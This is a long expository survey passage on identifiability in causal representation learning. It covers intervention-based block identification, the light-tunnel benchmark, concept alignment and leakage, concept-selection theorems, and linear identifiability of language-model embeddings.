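Many experiments can't change one latent variable at a time. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) shows what is identifiable when each perfect intervention hits an unknown set of variables. The data are pairs of observations, one before the intervention and one after. Such pairs might come from successive moments in a video or from deliberate changes to a neural network's activations. They provide more information than separate sessions because they show which aspects of a scene stayed the same.

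An intervention can change its targets and everything downstream of them, but all other variables keep their exact values. The theorem separates two variables if some intervention leaves one of them unchanged and not the other. In the researchers' example there are five variables, where variable 5 lies upstream of 3 and variable 3 lies upstream of 4. The interventions hit 3 alone, 3 and 4 together, or 4 and 5 together:

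| Variables hit | Variables that keep their values |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2 |

Variables 1 and 2 appear in every row of the right-hand column, variable 5 appears in two rows, and variables 3 and 4 appear in none. The blocks {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} are therefore identifiable, as are the arrows between them. Variable 5 has its own block even though no intervention targets it alone. Variables 3 and 4 share a block even though some interventions target only 3, because 3 causally influences 4, so those interventions change both.

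A second theorem can sometimes isolate a variable within a block. Variable 3 is the only variable in both of the target sets that leave 1, 2 and 5 unchanged. Its new value is therefore always independent of the old scene, whereas variable 4 sometimes keeps part of its old noise. If variable 3 is a single number, this is enough to recover it, but the theorem does not give the arrow between 3 and 4.

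If the photographer always changed the distance and the lamp together, nearness and brightness would form one block, and the learned coordinates could mix them in any invertible way. Arrows between blocks can still be useful. Yao and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, under mild structural assumptions, a model of blocks predicts the same effects as the detailed model for the same interventions. The block model can't predict the effect of changing only one variable in a block.

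### Invariances that nobody caused

The calculation with the two lamp sessions assumed only that nearness and brightness were independent in both sessions and that just the distribution of brightness differed. It did not depend on anyone having set the lamps. Suppose two shops photograph their goods in even daylight at the same range of distances, and one sells dark fabrics and the other pale china. If brightness has the same distributions as in the lamp sessions, the log ratio is again z2 − 1/2, and the model recovers brightness even though nobody has changed it.

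Yao and colleagues build their general framework on this observation. They assume that the researcher has several data sets or views and knows that some latent variables share a property across them. Two cameras that photograph the same scene share the exact values of some variables, and two sessions may share the distribution of some variables. They prove that a learned block is an invertible function of the shared variables alone if it keeps all the information about those variables and has the same shared property. They use this theorem to derive results for multiple views, interventions, time series and multiple prediction tasks. In their simulations, methods designed for interventions needed only a shared distribution.

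The theorem requires that the shared property fail for any function that also depends on other latent variables. This condition is demanding, and the flash shows why it matters. Yao and colleagues claim, as a corollary, that if the causal order of the targets is known, one soft intervention per variable identifies every latent variable up to elementwise maps. That claim contradicts the counterexample by Zhang and colleagues, in which one can always add the cause to the effect.

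The corollary's proof identifies the last variable in the causal order by its score, the slope of the log density in the direction of that variable. The score of brightness stays the same function when only the distribution of nearness changes. But if we describe the photographs by nearness and n, the score of n is −n in both sessions, so it doesn't change either. Brightness and n both pass the test, so the condition fails and the corollary appears to be wrong as stated.

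Identifying a variable from a shared property does not show what would happen if someone changed that variable. To find which variables cause which, Yao and colleagues add assumptions about either interventions or the form of the causal equations. For example, if each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, observational data usually reveal the direction of causation. One exception is when the functions are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

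Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe causal variables as those on which interventions are defined, so whether brightness is causal depends on which actions are possible. It qualifies if a lamp can set it. If people can only move the objects or repaint them, then nearness and n describe those actions just as well. Calling brightness causal also requires grounds for believing that the lamp changed brightness and left everything else alone. Those grounds have to come from knowledge of the experiment, because every identifiability theorem in this section assumes that interventions are isolated in this way.

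Correctly predicting the results of interventions that were not in the training data is also some reason to trust a model. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, their method can do this for new combinations of the soft interventions it was trained on. But a model can make such predictions without having the right variables. All three descriptions of the flash in the table above give the same correct prediction for a session in which the photographer moves more and the surfaces also vary more, and they differ only on the lamp.

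### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Zhang and colleagues tested such predictions on real cells, using a published experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of one or two of 105 genes. The data gave the expression levels of 5,000 genes in each of 8,907 untreated and 99,590 treated cells. Measuring a cell destroys it, so no cell could be measured both before and after an intervention. The researchers trained a VAE with 105 latent variables and a causal graph among them on the untreated cells and the cells with one altered gene. They kept the cells with two altered genes, which covered all 112 pairs in the experiment, for testing.

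| Interventions | R², all 5,000 genes | R², 20 most affected genes |
|---|---|---|
| One gene | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Two genes, never seen in training | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The right-hand column is more informative, because altering one or two genes probably leaves most of the others nearly unchanged, and a model can predict those well without any information about the intervention. An R² of 0.88 for unseen pairs is still a good result. For some pairs, the model generated the wrong groups of cells. The researchers suggest that the two genes may not act additively in these cases, and they leave the question to further biological research.

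To obtain a graph, the researchers reduced the number of latent variables until every one was the target of some intervention, which left seven groups of genes. They then trained the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. They report that this graph agrees with earlier findings and name two arrows that the original experiment supports, from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2. But the model assigns MAPK1 and ETS2 to the same latent variable, so these are a single arrow between groups. Nobody knows the true latent variables of these cells, and by the researchers' own theory, soft interventions would not identify them individually. Although the study is good evidence that the model predicts combined effects, it only weakly supports the claim that the seven variables are the real ones.

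### A physical system with known causes

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this problem by building an experiment whose latent variables they control. The experiment is a closed tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers in between. The polarisers are filters that block more or less light depending on the angle between them. The five latent variables are the strengths of the red, green and blue light and the two polariser angles. Sensors along the tunnel measure light and angles.

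A computer sets the five inputs and can make them depend on each other in any way, so the causal graph among them is artificial and only the mixing function is real. Success would therefore not have shown that CRL can discover causal relations in nature, but failure on such a simple system would be a bad sign for harder ones.

The team tested three published methods, matching the distribution of the inputs to each method's assumptions. They repeated every test with a deterministic simulator, in which a small neural network produced the images. Contrastive CRL, which Simon Buchholz and others introduced in 2023, assumes linear causal equations with Gaussian noise and one intervention per variable. It received 10,000 images from an ordinary setting and from each of five interventions. CITRIS, a method for time series by Phillip Lippe and others, also received the target of each intervention.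 The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Method | Score | Real data | Simulated data | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive CRL | Errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS | Mean R² with the matching variable | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with another variable | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

Contrastive CRL worked fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where each run returned a very different graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own errors, and the polarisers change the strength of both effects. Noise breaks the method's assumption that the same inputs always give the same image, and it can hide the subtle differences between distributions that the method must use to detect interventions. The explanation is plausible,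 and adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test it.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise can't be the main reason. The researchers could not find the cause, but they suspect that an error in one of CITRIS's interacting parts, such as the encoder, spreads to the others. They also left out the original procedure's step of using the true latent variables to choose among trained models, because a user with real data would not have those variables.

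The third method, by Dingling Yao and others, looks for latent variables shared by two views. It recovered the colours as a block from the camera images and the light sensors, even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It failed to recover either polariser angle from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor reading is almost a copy of the angle. The part of the model that handles the sensor learned the angle, but the part that handles the images did not.

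The physics of the tunnel may explain this result, though the researchers offer the explanation only as a conjecture after the fact. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a constant, so most of the image depends only on the difference between the two angles. If the whole image did, turning both polarisers by the same amount would leave it unchanged, and no method could recover θ1 and θ2 from images alone. The separate angles are visible only in a faint halo of reflections at the edge. A network of the same design found them there when the team trained it with the correct angles as labels, so the images contain the information, but the training method without labels did not find it.

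To guard against their own errors, Gamella and colleagues first reproduced experiments from the original papers, searched widely over training settings, and had help from Buchholz and Yao in running the code. Even so, they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would make CITRIS or the multiview method work. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, they published a correction, which mainly clarifies that different inputs do produce different images and fixes a statement about the R² score used for the multiview method. Neither point explains why the methods failed. Gamella and colleagues conclude that theory is no longer the only bottleneck and that the field should put as much effort into making its algorithms work reliably as into theory.

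More recent work has used the tunnel mainly for easier problems, in which the relevant variables are measured. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the data set from this benchmark to predict how a light sensor responds to the red light, given the measured settings of the other colours. *CDFM* (2026) reports that a model trained only on synthetic data performs strongly at recovering the causal graph among measured variables. *CausalVerse* (2025) addresses CRL but uses detailed simulations, which avoid the sensor noise that may have caused the contrastive method to fail.

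Finding the arrows remains difficult even when no variable is hidden. *CausalArena* (2026) ran GIES, an established search algorithm, on both observational and interventional measurements from the tunnel. GIES found 72 per cent of the true arrows, but 58 per cent of the arrows it drew were wrong.

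## From a recovered variable to a concept people understand

A method that recovered all five latent variables in the light tunnel would return five unlabelled columns of numbers, and someone would still have to work out which column represented the red light. Moran and Aragam divide this work into two questions: whether people can interpret a factor and, if they can, whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. In their view, identifiability partly answers the first question but not the second.

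Their example is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Unless two directions have equal variance, the result is unique up to signs. If someone measured nearness and brightness in an ordinary session with the stronger flash, the components would be proportional to the sum and difference of the two measurements. Anyone with enough measurements would find the same components, but few people have a word for "nearness plus brightness".

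Convention alone can also make factors unique. Linear factor analysis models the observations as x = Bz plus noise, where the entries of B, called loadings, measure how strongly each factor affects each observed feature. One traditional way to rule out rotations is to let the first feature depend only on the first factor, the second only on the first two factors, and so on. But the factors then depend on the order of the features. If a different gene is listed first in a table of genes, the first factor is tied to that gene instead. Moran and Aragam consider this a problem when the first few features have no special status.

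### Names from the observed features

Sparse links between factors and features are more informative. Suppose genes 1 and 2 respond only to process A, and genes 3 and 4 only to process B. If biologists know that genes 1 and 2 both help repair DNA, they can tentatively call A "DNA repair". If the factors were rotated by 45 degrees, all four genes would respond to both, and biologists would have no such basis for naming either one.

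These four genes are anchor features, which means that each depends on a single latent variable. In linear models, two anchors per factor are enough to exclude rotations. Under some further assumptions, researchers can find the anchors from the features' covariances, so they don't need to know them in advance. Moran and Aragam also describe a nonlinear version from 2022, in which each observed feature has a mask of zeros and ones that switches off the latent variables it doesn't depend on. With anchors and some conditions on the factors and the mixing function, the latent variables are identifiable up to elementwise maps. People can then also use the features that make a factor unique to work out what it is.

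This works only if the observed features have meanings of their own, as genes do through their known functions. A pixel has only a position, so a factor that brightens the upper left corner of a photograph could be a lamp, a cloud or a fault in the lens. A factor can also be easy to interpret but useless. In genomics, for example, some factors reflect batch effects, such as differences due to the day a laboratory processed the samples. Moran and Aragam regard how to handle such factors as an open question.

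They also point out that "meaningful" has no formal definition. "Size" may refer to physical size, file size or the size of a population. Each is a kind of largeness, but their units are not comparable. Similarly, in the photographs, a coordinate that enlarges a disc against a plain background could mean that the disc is nearer or bigger, and choosing between the two names requires facts that are not in the picture.

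### The name-transfer game

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as communication between a machine and a particular person. The person has a vocabulary of named concepts c1, …, cm, while the machine has unnamed coordinates. Communication works if the person can apply the names to the coordinates without changing what the names mean.

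A person might have a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's coordinates. When they turn the nearness knob, the third coordinate rises steadily and the others stay still, so they name the third coordinate "nearness". That name would be misleading if the brightness knob also moved the third coordinate.

The formal version requires that every coordinate used for communication have the form

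ẑj = μj(cπ(j), εj),

where π(j) picks out one concept and εj is independent noise. A representation is aligned if it meets two conditions:

- As long as the concept cπ(j) stays fixed, ẑj does not change when someone forcibly changes the other concepts. Every concept in the relevant vocabulary has at least one coordinate.
- Averaged over the noise, ẑj either always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

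Marconato and colleagues prove that the condition on dependence is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is strictly stronger. They allow several coordinates to depend on one concept, as when a machine records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a person can trace both readings to the same source.

The theorems in the earlier sections compare a representation with the variables that generated the data, whereas alignment compares it with a particular person's concepts, which may be quite different. For example, most people recognise redness but know nothing about the biological processes that ripen an apple. A colour-blind person may be unable to tell apart two wavelengths that both helped to produce an image.

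In the flash example, when nearness influences brightness, nonlinear ICA recovers nearness and the noise term n, which mainly reflects the object's surface. A shopkeeper who sorts goods into dark and pale ones has a concept close to n. A photographer who checks the exposure needs the brightness in the picture, which depends on both nearness and n. The representation is therefore roughly aligned with the shopkeeper's concept but not with the photographer's, although the theorem holds for both.

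### How a correct coordinate can scramble a concept

Disentanglement restricts what a coordinate depends on, but not the form of the dependence. Requiring the map to be invertible rules out coordinates such as the square of nearness, but an invertible map can still shuffle the values.

Suppose nearness is uniform between 0 and 1, and the learned coordinate swaps its first two decimal digits:

| Nearness | Learned coordinate |
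|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.21 | 0.12 |

This map loses no information, since swapping the digits again recovers nearness. But a tiny movement of the object can move the coordinate from one end of its range to the other, so nobody could tell from the display that the coordinate tracks nearness. The correlation between the two columns over all values is only 0.20.

Most theorems in the earlier sections assume smooth functions, which excludes this example. A continuous invertible function on an unbroken interval must always rise or always fall, so these theorems provide the monotone map that alignment requires. They do not provide it if the range has gaps. Suppose a studio photographs objects only at distances of 1 to 2 metres, 3 to 4 metres and 5 to 6 metres, and the learned coordinate adds 2 to every distance in the closest band, subtracts 2 in the middle band and leaves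 the farthest band alone. This map is smooth and invertible at every distance that occurs, so a guarantee up to elementwise invertible maps does not exclude it. But the coordinate reverses the order of the closest and middle bands. If the three bands are equally common, its correlation with distance is 0.52.

Continuity doesn't help with categories. Six categories have 720 invertible relabellings, and only two of these preserve or exactly reverse the order of an ordered scale. This ambiguity does little harm if the categories are animal species, because one labelled example of each is enough to attach the names, but it matters more for shirt sizes, whose order is part of their meaning.

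Even a monotone map may be hard to use. If a coordinate barely changes over most distances and then rises sharply in the last few centimetres, it is hard to judge distances from it. Marconato and colleagues note that an application can impose a stricter condition, and one of their suggested measures already does. It checks whether pairs of concept values that are farther apart for the person are also farther apart for the machine. The cube of nearness is monotone but would fail this check. Moving from 0 to 1 is a larger step than moving from 1 to 1.9, but after cubing, the steps are 1 and about 5.9. A poor score on this measure can therefore mean that the coordinate is curved rather than misaligned.

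### Concepts that belong together or influence each other

People don't always need one coordinate per concept. For instance, they can follow an object's position in polar coordinates, although each coordinate mixes horizontal and vertical position. Marconato and colleagues define blockwise alignment, where a block of coordinates matches a block of concepts. The map between them must be invertible on average, and the person must be able to anticipate what it does. A block that mixes the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably fail, because a change in one would unexpectedly alter the representation of the other. Some smooth, invertible distortions of position would also be too complicated to follow. There is no formula for which maps people can anticipate, so the researchers recommend user studies.

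Causal relations among the concepts complicate the game. A person who heats a piece of metal expects its colour to change, and would not call a coordinate "temperature" if it lacked this effect. With the flash on, turning the knob for nearness also brightens the object, so both coordinates change even when the alignment is perfect. To tell the coordinates apart, the person has to fix the brightness as well, for example with a lamp. Marconato and colleagues prove that blockwise alignment is enough to ensure that, when the person sets the concepts in one block directly, the corresponding coordinates do not respond to changes in the other blocks.

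The game goes only from the person's concepts to the machine's coordinates. If the machine has its own causal model of the coordinates, that model can be wrong even if every coordinate is named correctly. For example, it might omit the link between nearness and brightness and predict that moving an object closer doesn't change its brightness.

### Concept leakage

Labels make it easy to check that a coordinate varies with its concept, but not that it varies with nothing else. Suppose nearness (z1) and brightness (z2) are independent with variance 1, and a network trained on labels for nearness computes z1 + 0.2 z2. This coordinate has a correlation of 0.98 with nearness, but someone who uses it to guess whether an object is brighter than average will be right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The coordinate for nearness therefore contains some information about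 brightness, which researchers call concept leakage.

Marconato and colleagues describe a test on dSprites, a collection of images of simple white shapes, or sprites, on a black background. A network learns the shape and size of each sprite from full labels, with the sprite always in the centre. A second model then receives only the network's coordinates for shape and size, and must decide whether a sprite is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. When information about position leaks into these coordinates, the second model does better than chance, although shape and size are unrelated to position. No training image had a sprite near the edge, so the network was never trained to keep position out of the coordinates for such images.

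The measure of leakage uses a label that depends only on factors the coordinates should ignore, with those factors set independently of the rest. Leakage is how much the label's best achievable average log-likelihood improves when a predictor can use the coordinates. It is at least the mutual information between the coordinates and the label, and at most the mutual information between the ignored factors and the label. Leakage is zero if the coordinates contain no information about the ignored factors, which is the case for aligned coordinates.

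The paper also claims the converse, that zero leakage implies the coordinates contain no such information. This appears to be a mistake, because it applies the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. The label is a function of the ignored factors, possibly with noise, so the coordinates can carry less information about the label than about those factors, but not more. In the dSprites test, a coordinate might reveal how far a sprite lies towards the top left. If positions along the two diagonals vary independently, that coordinate would not help distinguish top right from bottom left, and the measured leakage would be zero. A convincing test therefore needs several different labels.

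Other researchers attribute leakage to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous coordinates. A coordinate for "has a tail" might be 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, which both mean yes, and a classifier could use the difference to tell the animals apart. Marconato and colleagues reply that leakage occurs because the coordinate depends on something other than tails. The two explanations seem compatible, since continuous values allow the coordinate to carry extra information and the unwanted dependence supplies that information.

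### Where the meaning comes from

The distribution of the data doesn't determine which variables people care about, so this information has to come from elsewhere. Moran and Aragam list concept labels, metadata and notes about experimental conditions as possible sources. But a label from a public data set may have a familiar name but not the meaning its user has in mind, and a doctor may need concepts that mean nothing to a patient. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person who will use it.

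An elementwise identifiability theorem doesn't name the recovered variables, but it can greatly reduce the number of labeled examples needed to name them. Marconato and colleagues consider yes-or-no concepts and a representation that contains all the information about them but mixes them arbitrarily. Matching the representation to m concepts may take up to 2 to the power of m examples. If each coordinate already matches one concept, the number grows only in proportion to m. For ten concepts, that means roughly ten examples, compared with 1,024 in the worst case for the mixed representation.

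### Identifying only the chosen concepts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, make the outside information part of the theorem. They assume that the concepts of interest are linear in some latent space. A one-dimensional concept is a vector a, and its value for an observation with latent vector z is the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩. Observations with the same value b lie in a flat slice of the latent space, called an affine subspace. A concept with several dimensions, such as "small and dark red", fixes several weighted sums.

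The data consist of an ordinary collection of observations and several further collections that someone has selected for particular concept values. The selection is imprecise, and the theorem assumes Gaussian errors with variance σ². Selecting for the value b changes the density p(z) to

pb(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)²/(2σ²)).

Suppose that σ = 1 and someone picks out one set of photographs with brightness around 1 and another with brightness around −1. The original density cancels when we compare the two sets:

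log [p1(z)/p−1(z)] = 2 z2 + a constant.

The ratio depends only on brightness. This holds even though nearness influences brightness through the flash, because p(z) can be any density. If we describe the photographs by nearness and n, brightness is still a weighted sum, 0.8 z1 + 0.6 n, and the ratio is the same. So the selected photographs single out brightness itself, whereas the session number singled out n. But whoever selects them must already be able to judge brightness, at least roughly.

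The calculation resembles the one for the two lamp sessions, but the lamps changed the brightness, whereas here someone has only chosen among existing photographs. When the flash is on, selecting bright photographs also selects near objects, so the selected sets don't show whether nearness affects brightness or the other way round. The theorem identifies the concepts without establishing the causal relations between them.

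For n one-dimensional concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 1 selected collections besides the ordinary one. The mixing function must be differentiable and map different latent vectors to different observations, and no concept may be a weighted sum of the others. For any two concepts, some collection must select for the first but not the second, and the pattern of selection must have full rank. Some combination of the collections must also cancel the squared terms in the log ratios while keeping a linear term for every concept.

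For nearness and brightness, one could collect near objects, bright objects, and objects that are both far and dim. Adding the first two log ratios and subtracting the third cancels the squared terms and leaves a weighted sum of nearness and brightness. If the third collection instead contained objects that are both near and bright, with the same target values as the first two, the linear terms would also cancel and the condition would fail.

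Under these conditions, the concepts' values are identifiable up to order, scale and a shift. Each recovered value is therefore a linear function of the true one, which is stronger than the monotone relation that alignment requires. The number of collections needed does not depend on the dimension of the latent space. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Their theorem requires about seven collections, while identifying the whole space would take about 1,000. An iVAE-style proof would require 11 for the same five concepts.

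The theorem assumes a gradual selection around a target value, which may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Someone who collects "bright" photographs will often keep everything above some threshold instead. The log ratio is then the same for all the photographs kept, so it does not show how bright each one is.

The simulations used a mixture of Gaussians as the ordinary distribution and n + 1 selected collections. The table gives averages over five runs:

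| Concepts | Latent dimensions | Mixing | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | Nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | Linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With three or four concepts, R² stays high while MCC is usually below 0.9. The models evidently captured the concepts well as a group but did not separate them completely, although, according to the theorem, the data determine each one. For comparison, the 30-degree rotation in the first section had an MCC of 0.87.

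Rajendran and colleagues also applied the idea to LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that the model had already learned a linear concept of truthfulness, and used pairs of true and false answers to find it. Adding a suitable direction to the model's activations raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 25.7 to 28.8 per cent. Their own variant, which adapts the direction to each question, reached 29.5 per cent but also changed the model's other predictions more. The experiment shows that the direction is somewhat useful, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers assumed that the linear concept existed.

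### Concepts without concept labels

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, ask to what extent concepts can be identified from data labeled only by class, such as "shark" or "turtle". They assume that concepts are independent of each other once the class is known, but they don't assume that concepts are linear or that distributions belong to a particular family.

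One way to separate concepts is to compare classes that involve different ones. For example, sharks involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two isolates "shell", the only concept that turtles have and sharks lack. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle concepts, but these two may remain mixed with each other because both are present in sharks and absent in turtles. Separating them requires further classes, such as a predator without a sleek body.

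The full theorem states this requirement precisely as a condition called structural diversity. Each class-dependent concept must have a set of classes in which only one class involves it and the other classes together involve every other class-dependent concept. If this condition and some technical ones hold, preferring models with few links between classes and concepts makes every class-dependent concept identifiable up to order and an invertible map. Concepts that don't vary with the class, such as lighting, are identifiable only as a block unless their links to the observed features are also sparse. Structural diversity fails for dog breeds if the only concepts are "barks" and "furry", since all breeds share both.

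When the condition fails for some concepts, the pairwise comparisons still apply to others, which is an advantage over theorems that need every assumption to hold everywhere. The theorem also assumes an unbroken range of latent values, so the learned coordinates can't rearrange separate bands as in the studio example. One weakness is that the proof takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, even though these are discrete, since an image either has the label "shark" or does not.

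"Concept" means different things in the two theorems. In Rajendran and colleagues' theorem, people choose the concept by selecting data for it, while in Zheng and colleagues' theorem, a concept is any latent variable that meets the assumptions, whether or not people would name it. One of those assumptions is conditional independence given the class. If nearness influences brightness within every class, the theorem does not apply to that pair, and a model may again find a noise term.

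In the experiments on real images, the researchers named the coordinates themselves. They trained models on five image collections, varied one coordinate at a time and looked at what changed. For pictures of clothing, they described three coordinates for pullovers as sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, and three for ankle boots as heel height, ankle width and toe box width. They chose to show the coordinates with the largest standard deviations. The changes seem easy to recognise, but the researchers knew what they hoped to find. In simulations, where the true variables were available, data that met the conditions gave a higher MCC and less variation between runs than data without the structural conditions.

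### Tests with people

Asking people who did not build the model is a better test of whether a factor is interpretable. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues did this for topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. They showed people a topic's most probable words along with one word that did not belong, and asked them to find the intruder. People can do this reliably only if the topic's own words form a coherent group. The researchers found that models that were better at predicting unseen text sometimes had topics that made less sense to people, so a good statistical fit can't replace asking them.

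In 2021, Andrew Ross and colleagues introduced interactive reconstruction, a test for generative models in which participants adjust the coordinates of a representation until the output matches a target. The test resembles the name-transfer game, except that participants control the machine's coordinates instead of the person's concepts. On synthetic data, performance distinguished disentangled from entangled models more reliably than the other methods the researchers tried. The result supports the idea that disentanglement helps people use a representation. But participants can match a target without having a name for any coordinate, so success shows that they can anticipate a coordinate's effects but doesn't show that the coordinate matches a concept they already had.

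Neither study tested whether identifiability itself makes a representation easier to understand. A study could do so by training several models that fit the data equally well, some with a guarantee of identifiability and some without, and giving both kinds to the same participants. PCA suggests that the guarantee alone would make little difference, whereas separating variables that people already distinguish would probably help.

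People also don't need perfect alignment to understand an explanation. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what words mean. A machine that explains why it classified an apple as ripe needs to be aligned on red and green, but not on blue. People can still misunderstand an explanation whose concepts are all aligned if they are distracted or get too much information at once. How much misalignment is tolerable depends on the task, and only experiments with users can determine the amount.

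### Structure without a name

Alignment takes the person's vocabulary as the standard. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that this may hide real structure that people have no words for. They also question the assumption that the world has one privileged set of true latent variables, which a good representation should recover up to order and scale. In their view, identifiability concerns what stays the same across all explanations that fit the evidence, not which entities exist.

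Which variables researchers can separate depends on what they can do to a system. Joshi and colleagues call the interactions that a system makes available "affordances", and illustrate the point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if every change in a collection of texts alters the sentiment and the topic together, no method can recover the two separately from those texts. It may be possible with other texts, in which one changes without the other.

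They connect this view with structuralism, the position in the philosophy of science that knowledge concerns relations rather than the things related. Henri Poincaré argued that scientific revolutions may replace the entities in a theory while many of its equations survive. In the photographs example, we don't need to decide whether brightness or n is the true variable. We can say which descriptions fit the sessions, which of those also explain the lamp, and what they all predict.

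On this view, true latent variables are still useful as reference points. Researchers need them in simulations to test whether a method recovers what a theorem implies it can. But a theorem that assumes true variables of a certain kind does not show that a real system has them.

Some evidence suggests that structure without a name can be worth learning. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by Lisa Schut and others in which chess grandmasters improved after learning concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. A search restricted to concepts already in the chess literature could have missed these. Joshi and colleagues suggest that people may need to coin new words in such cases.

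This conflicts less with the alignment view than it seems to. A user who has to act on an explanation today needs concepts they already understand, but people can learn new ones. Once someone can recognise a new concept and anticipate its effects, a machine can be aligned with it too. Joshi and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of projecting familiar concepts onto structure that does not match them.

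Identifiability helps us decide when a new word is worthwhile. The rotated coordinate w1 from the first section has no everyday name either, but the next training run might return a different rotation, so a word for w1 would describe only one run. A coordinate that every solution contains is a better candidate for a new word, even if people need time to learn what it is.

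## Whether the features of a trained language model are uniquely determined

The features of a language model can fail to be unique in two ways. Another model that makes exactly the same predictions may have different activations (the numbers its layers compute) for the same text. And a single model's activations can be split into features in many ways.

### From equal predictions to a linear map

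A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Its last layer turns the text x into a vector e(x) of M numbers, called an embedding. Every token y in the vocabulary also has a vector v(y) of the same length, and the model computes

p(y|x) = exp(e(x) · v(y)) / Σy′ exp(e(x) · v(y′)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that these probabilities determine e(x) up to a linear map. Suppose a second model with vectors e′ and v′ gives the same probabilities for every text. The ratio of the probabilities of two tokens A and B doesn't contain the sum in the denominator, so taking logarithms gives

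e(x) · [v(A) − v(B)] = e′(x) · [v′(A) − v′(B)].

Each pair of tokens supplies one linear equation of this kind. If we take M pairs and write their difference vectors as the columns of two matrices L and L′, the equations become

Lᵀ e(x) = L′ᵀ e′(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then e′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ e(x). The matrix in front of e(x) is the same for every text, so the two embeddings differ only by a linear map. The diversity condition is the requirement that suitable pairs exist. It requires a vocabulary of at least M + 1 tokens, which is rarely a problem. For example, the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

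For example, suppose a model describes photographs, and its embedding consists of the nearness z1 and the brightness z2 of the object. The token "near" has the vector (1, 0), "bright" has (0, 1) and "the" has (0, 0). A second model uses the embedding (z1 + z2, z2) and the vector (1, −1) for "near", and the other two vectors are the same. If z = (1, 1), the dot product for "near" is 1 in the first model and 2 − 1 = 1 in the second. The two models make the same predictions for every text, but the first coordinate is nearness in one and nearness plus brightness in the other.

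Roeder and colleagues compared four published GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each representation to its main components and found the linear combinations that correlated best between models. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers, which is consistent with the theory. In a smaller experiment on images, linear similarity rose with more data, larger networks and longer training. Neither test measures how well single coordinates match, because the method can recombine them freely.

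The derivation also applies only to the last layer. An earlier layer can change without affecting the predictions if later layers undo the change, for instance when two neurons swap places along with their connections. Much of the research on features in language models uses earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

### What the linear map preserves

As with any linear map, some weighted sum of the coordinates still equals nearness, though in the example its weights change from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Parallel lines also stay parallel, so if the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are parallel in one model, they are parallel in the others.

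Feature directions can differ in angle and length between models that make the same predictions. Raising nearness alone moves the first model's embedding along (1, 0), and raising brightness alone moves it along (0, 1). In the second model, these directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of perpendicular. The cosine between two directions is therefore a property of a particular model that its predictions don't determine. The second model also has two candidates for "the nearness direction", because the weights that read nearness, (1, −1), differ from the direction in which nearness moves the embedding, (1, 0).

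If the diversity condition fails, even less is certain. Suppose the embedding has a third coordinate, but every token vector has a zero there. That coordinate doesn't affect the predictions, so it can be any function of the text. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) covers this case and models of unequal dimension. It proves that models with the same predictions are linearly related once their embeddings and token vectors are projected onto the parts that affect the dot products. Under suitable conditions, a linear property then holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none. In one illustration, a flat boundary separates English texts from others in two such models, although the second model distorts parallelograms present in the first.

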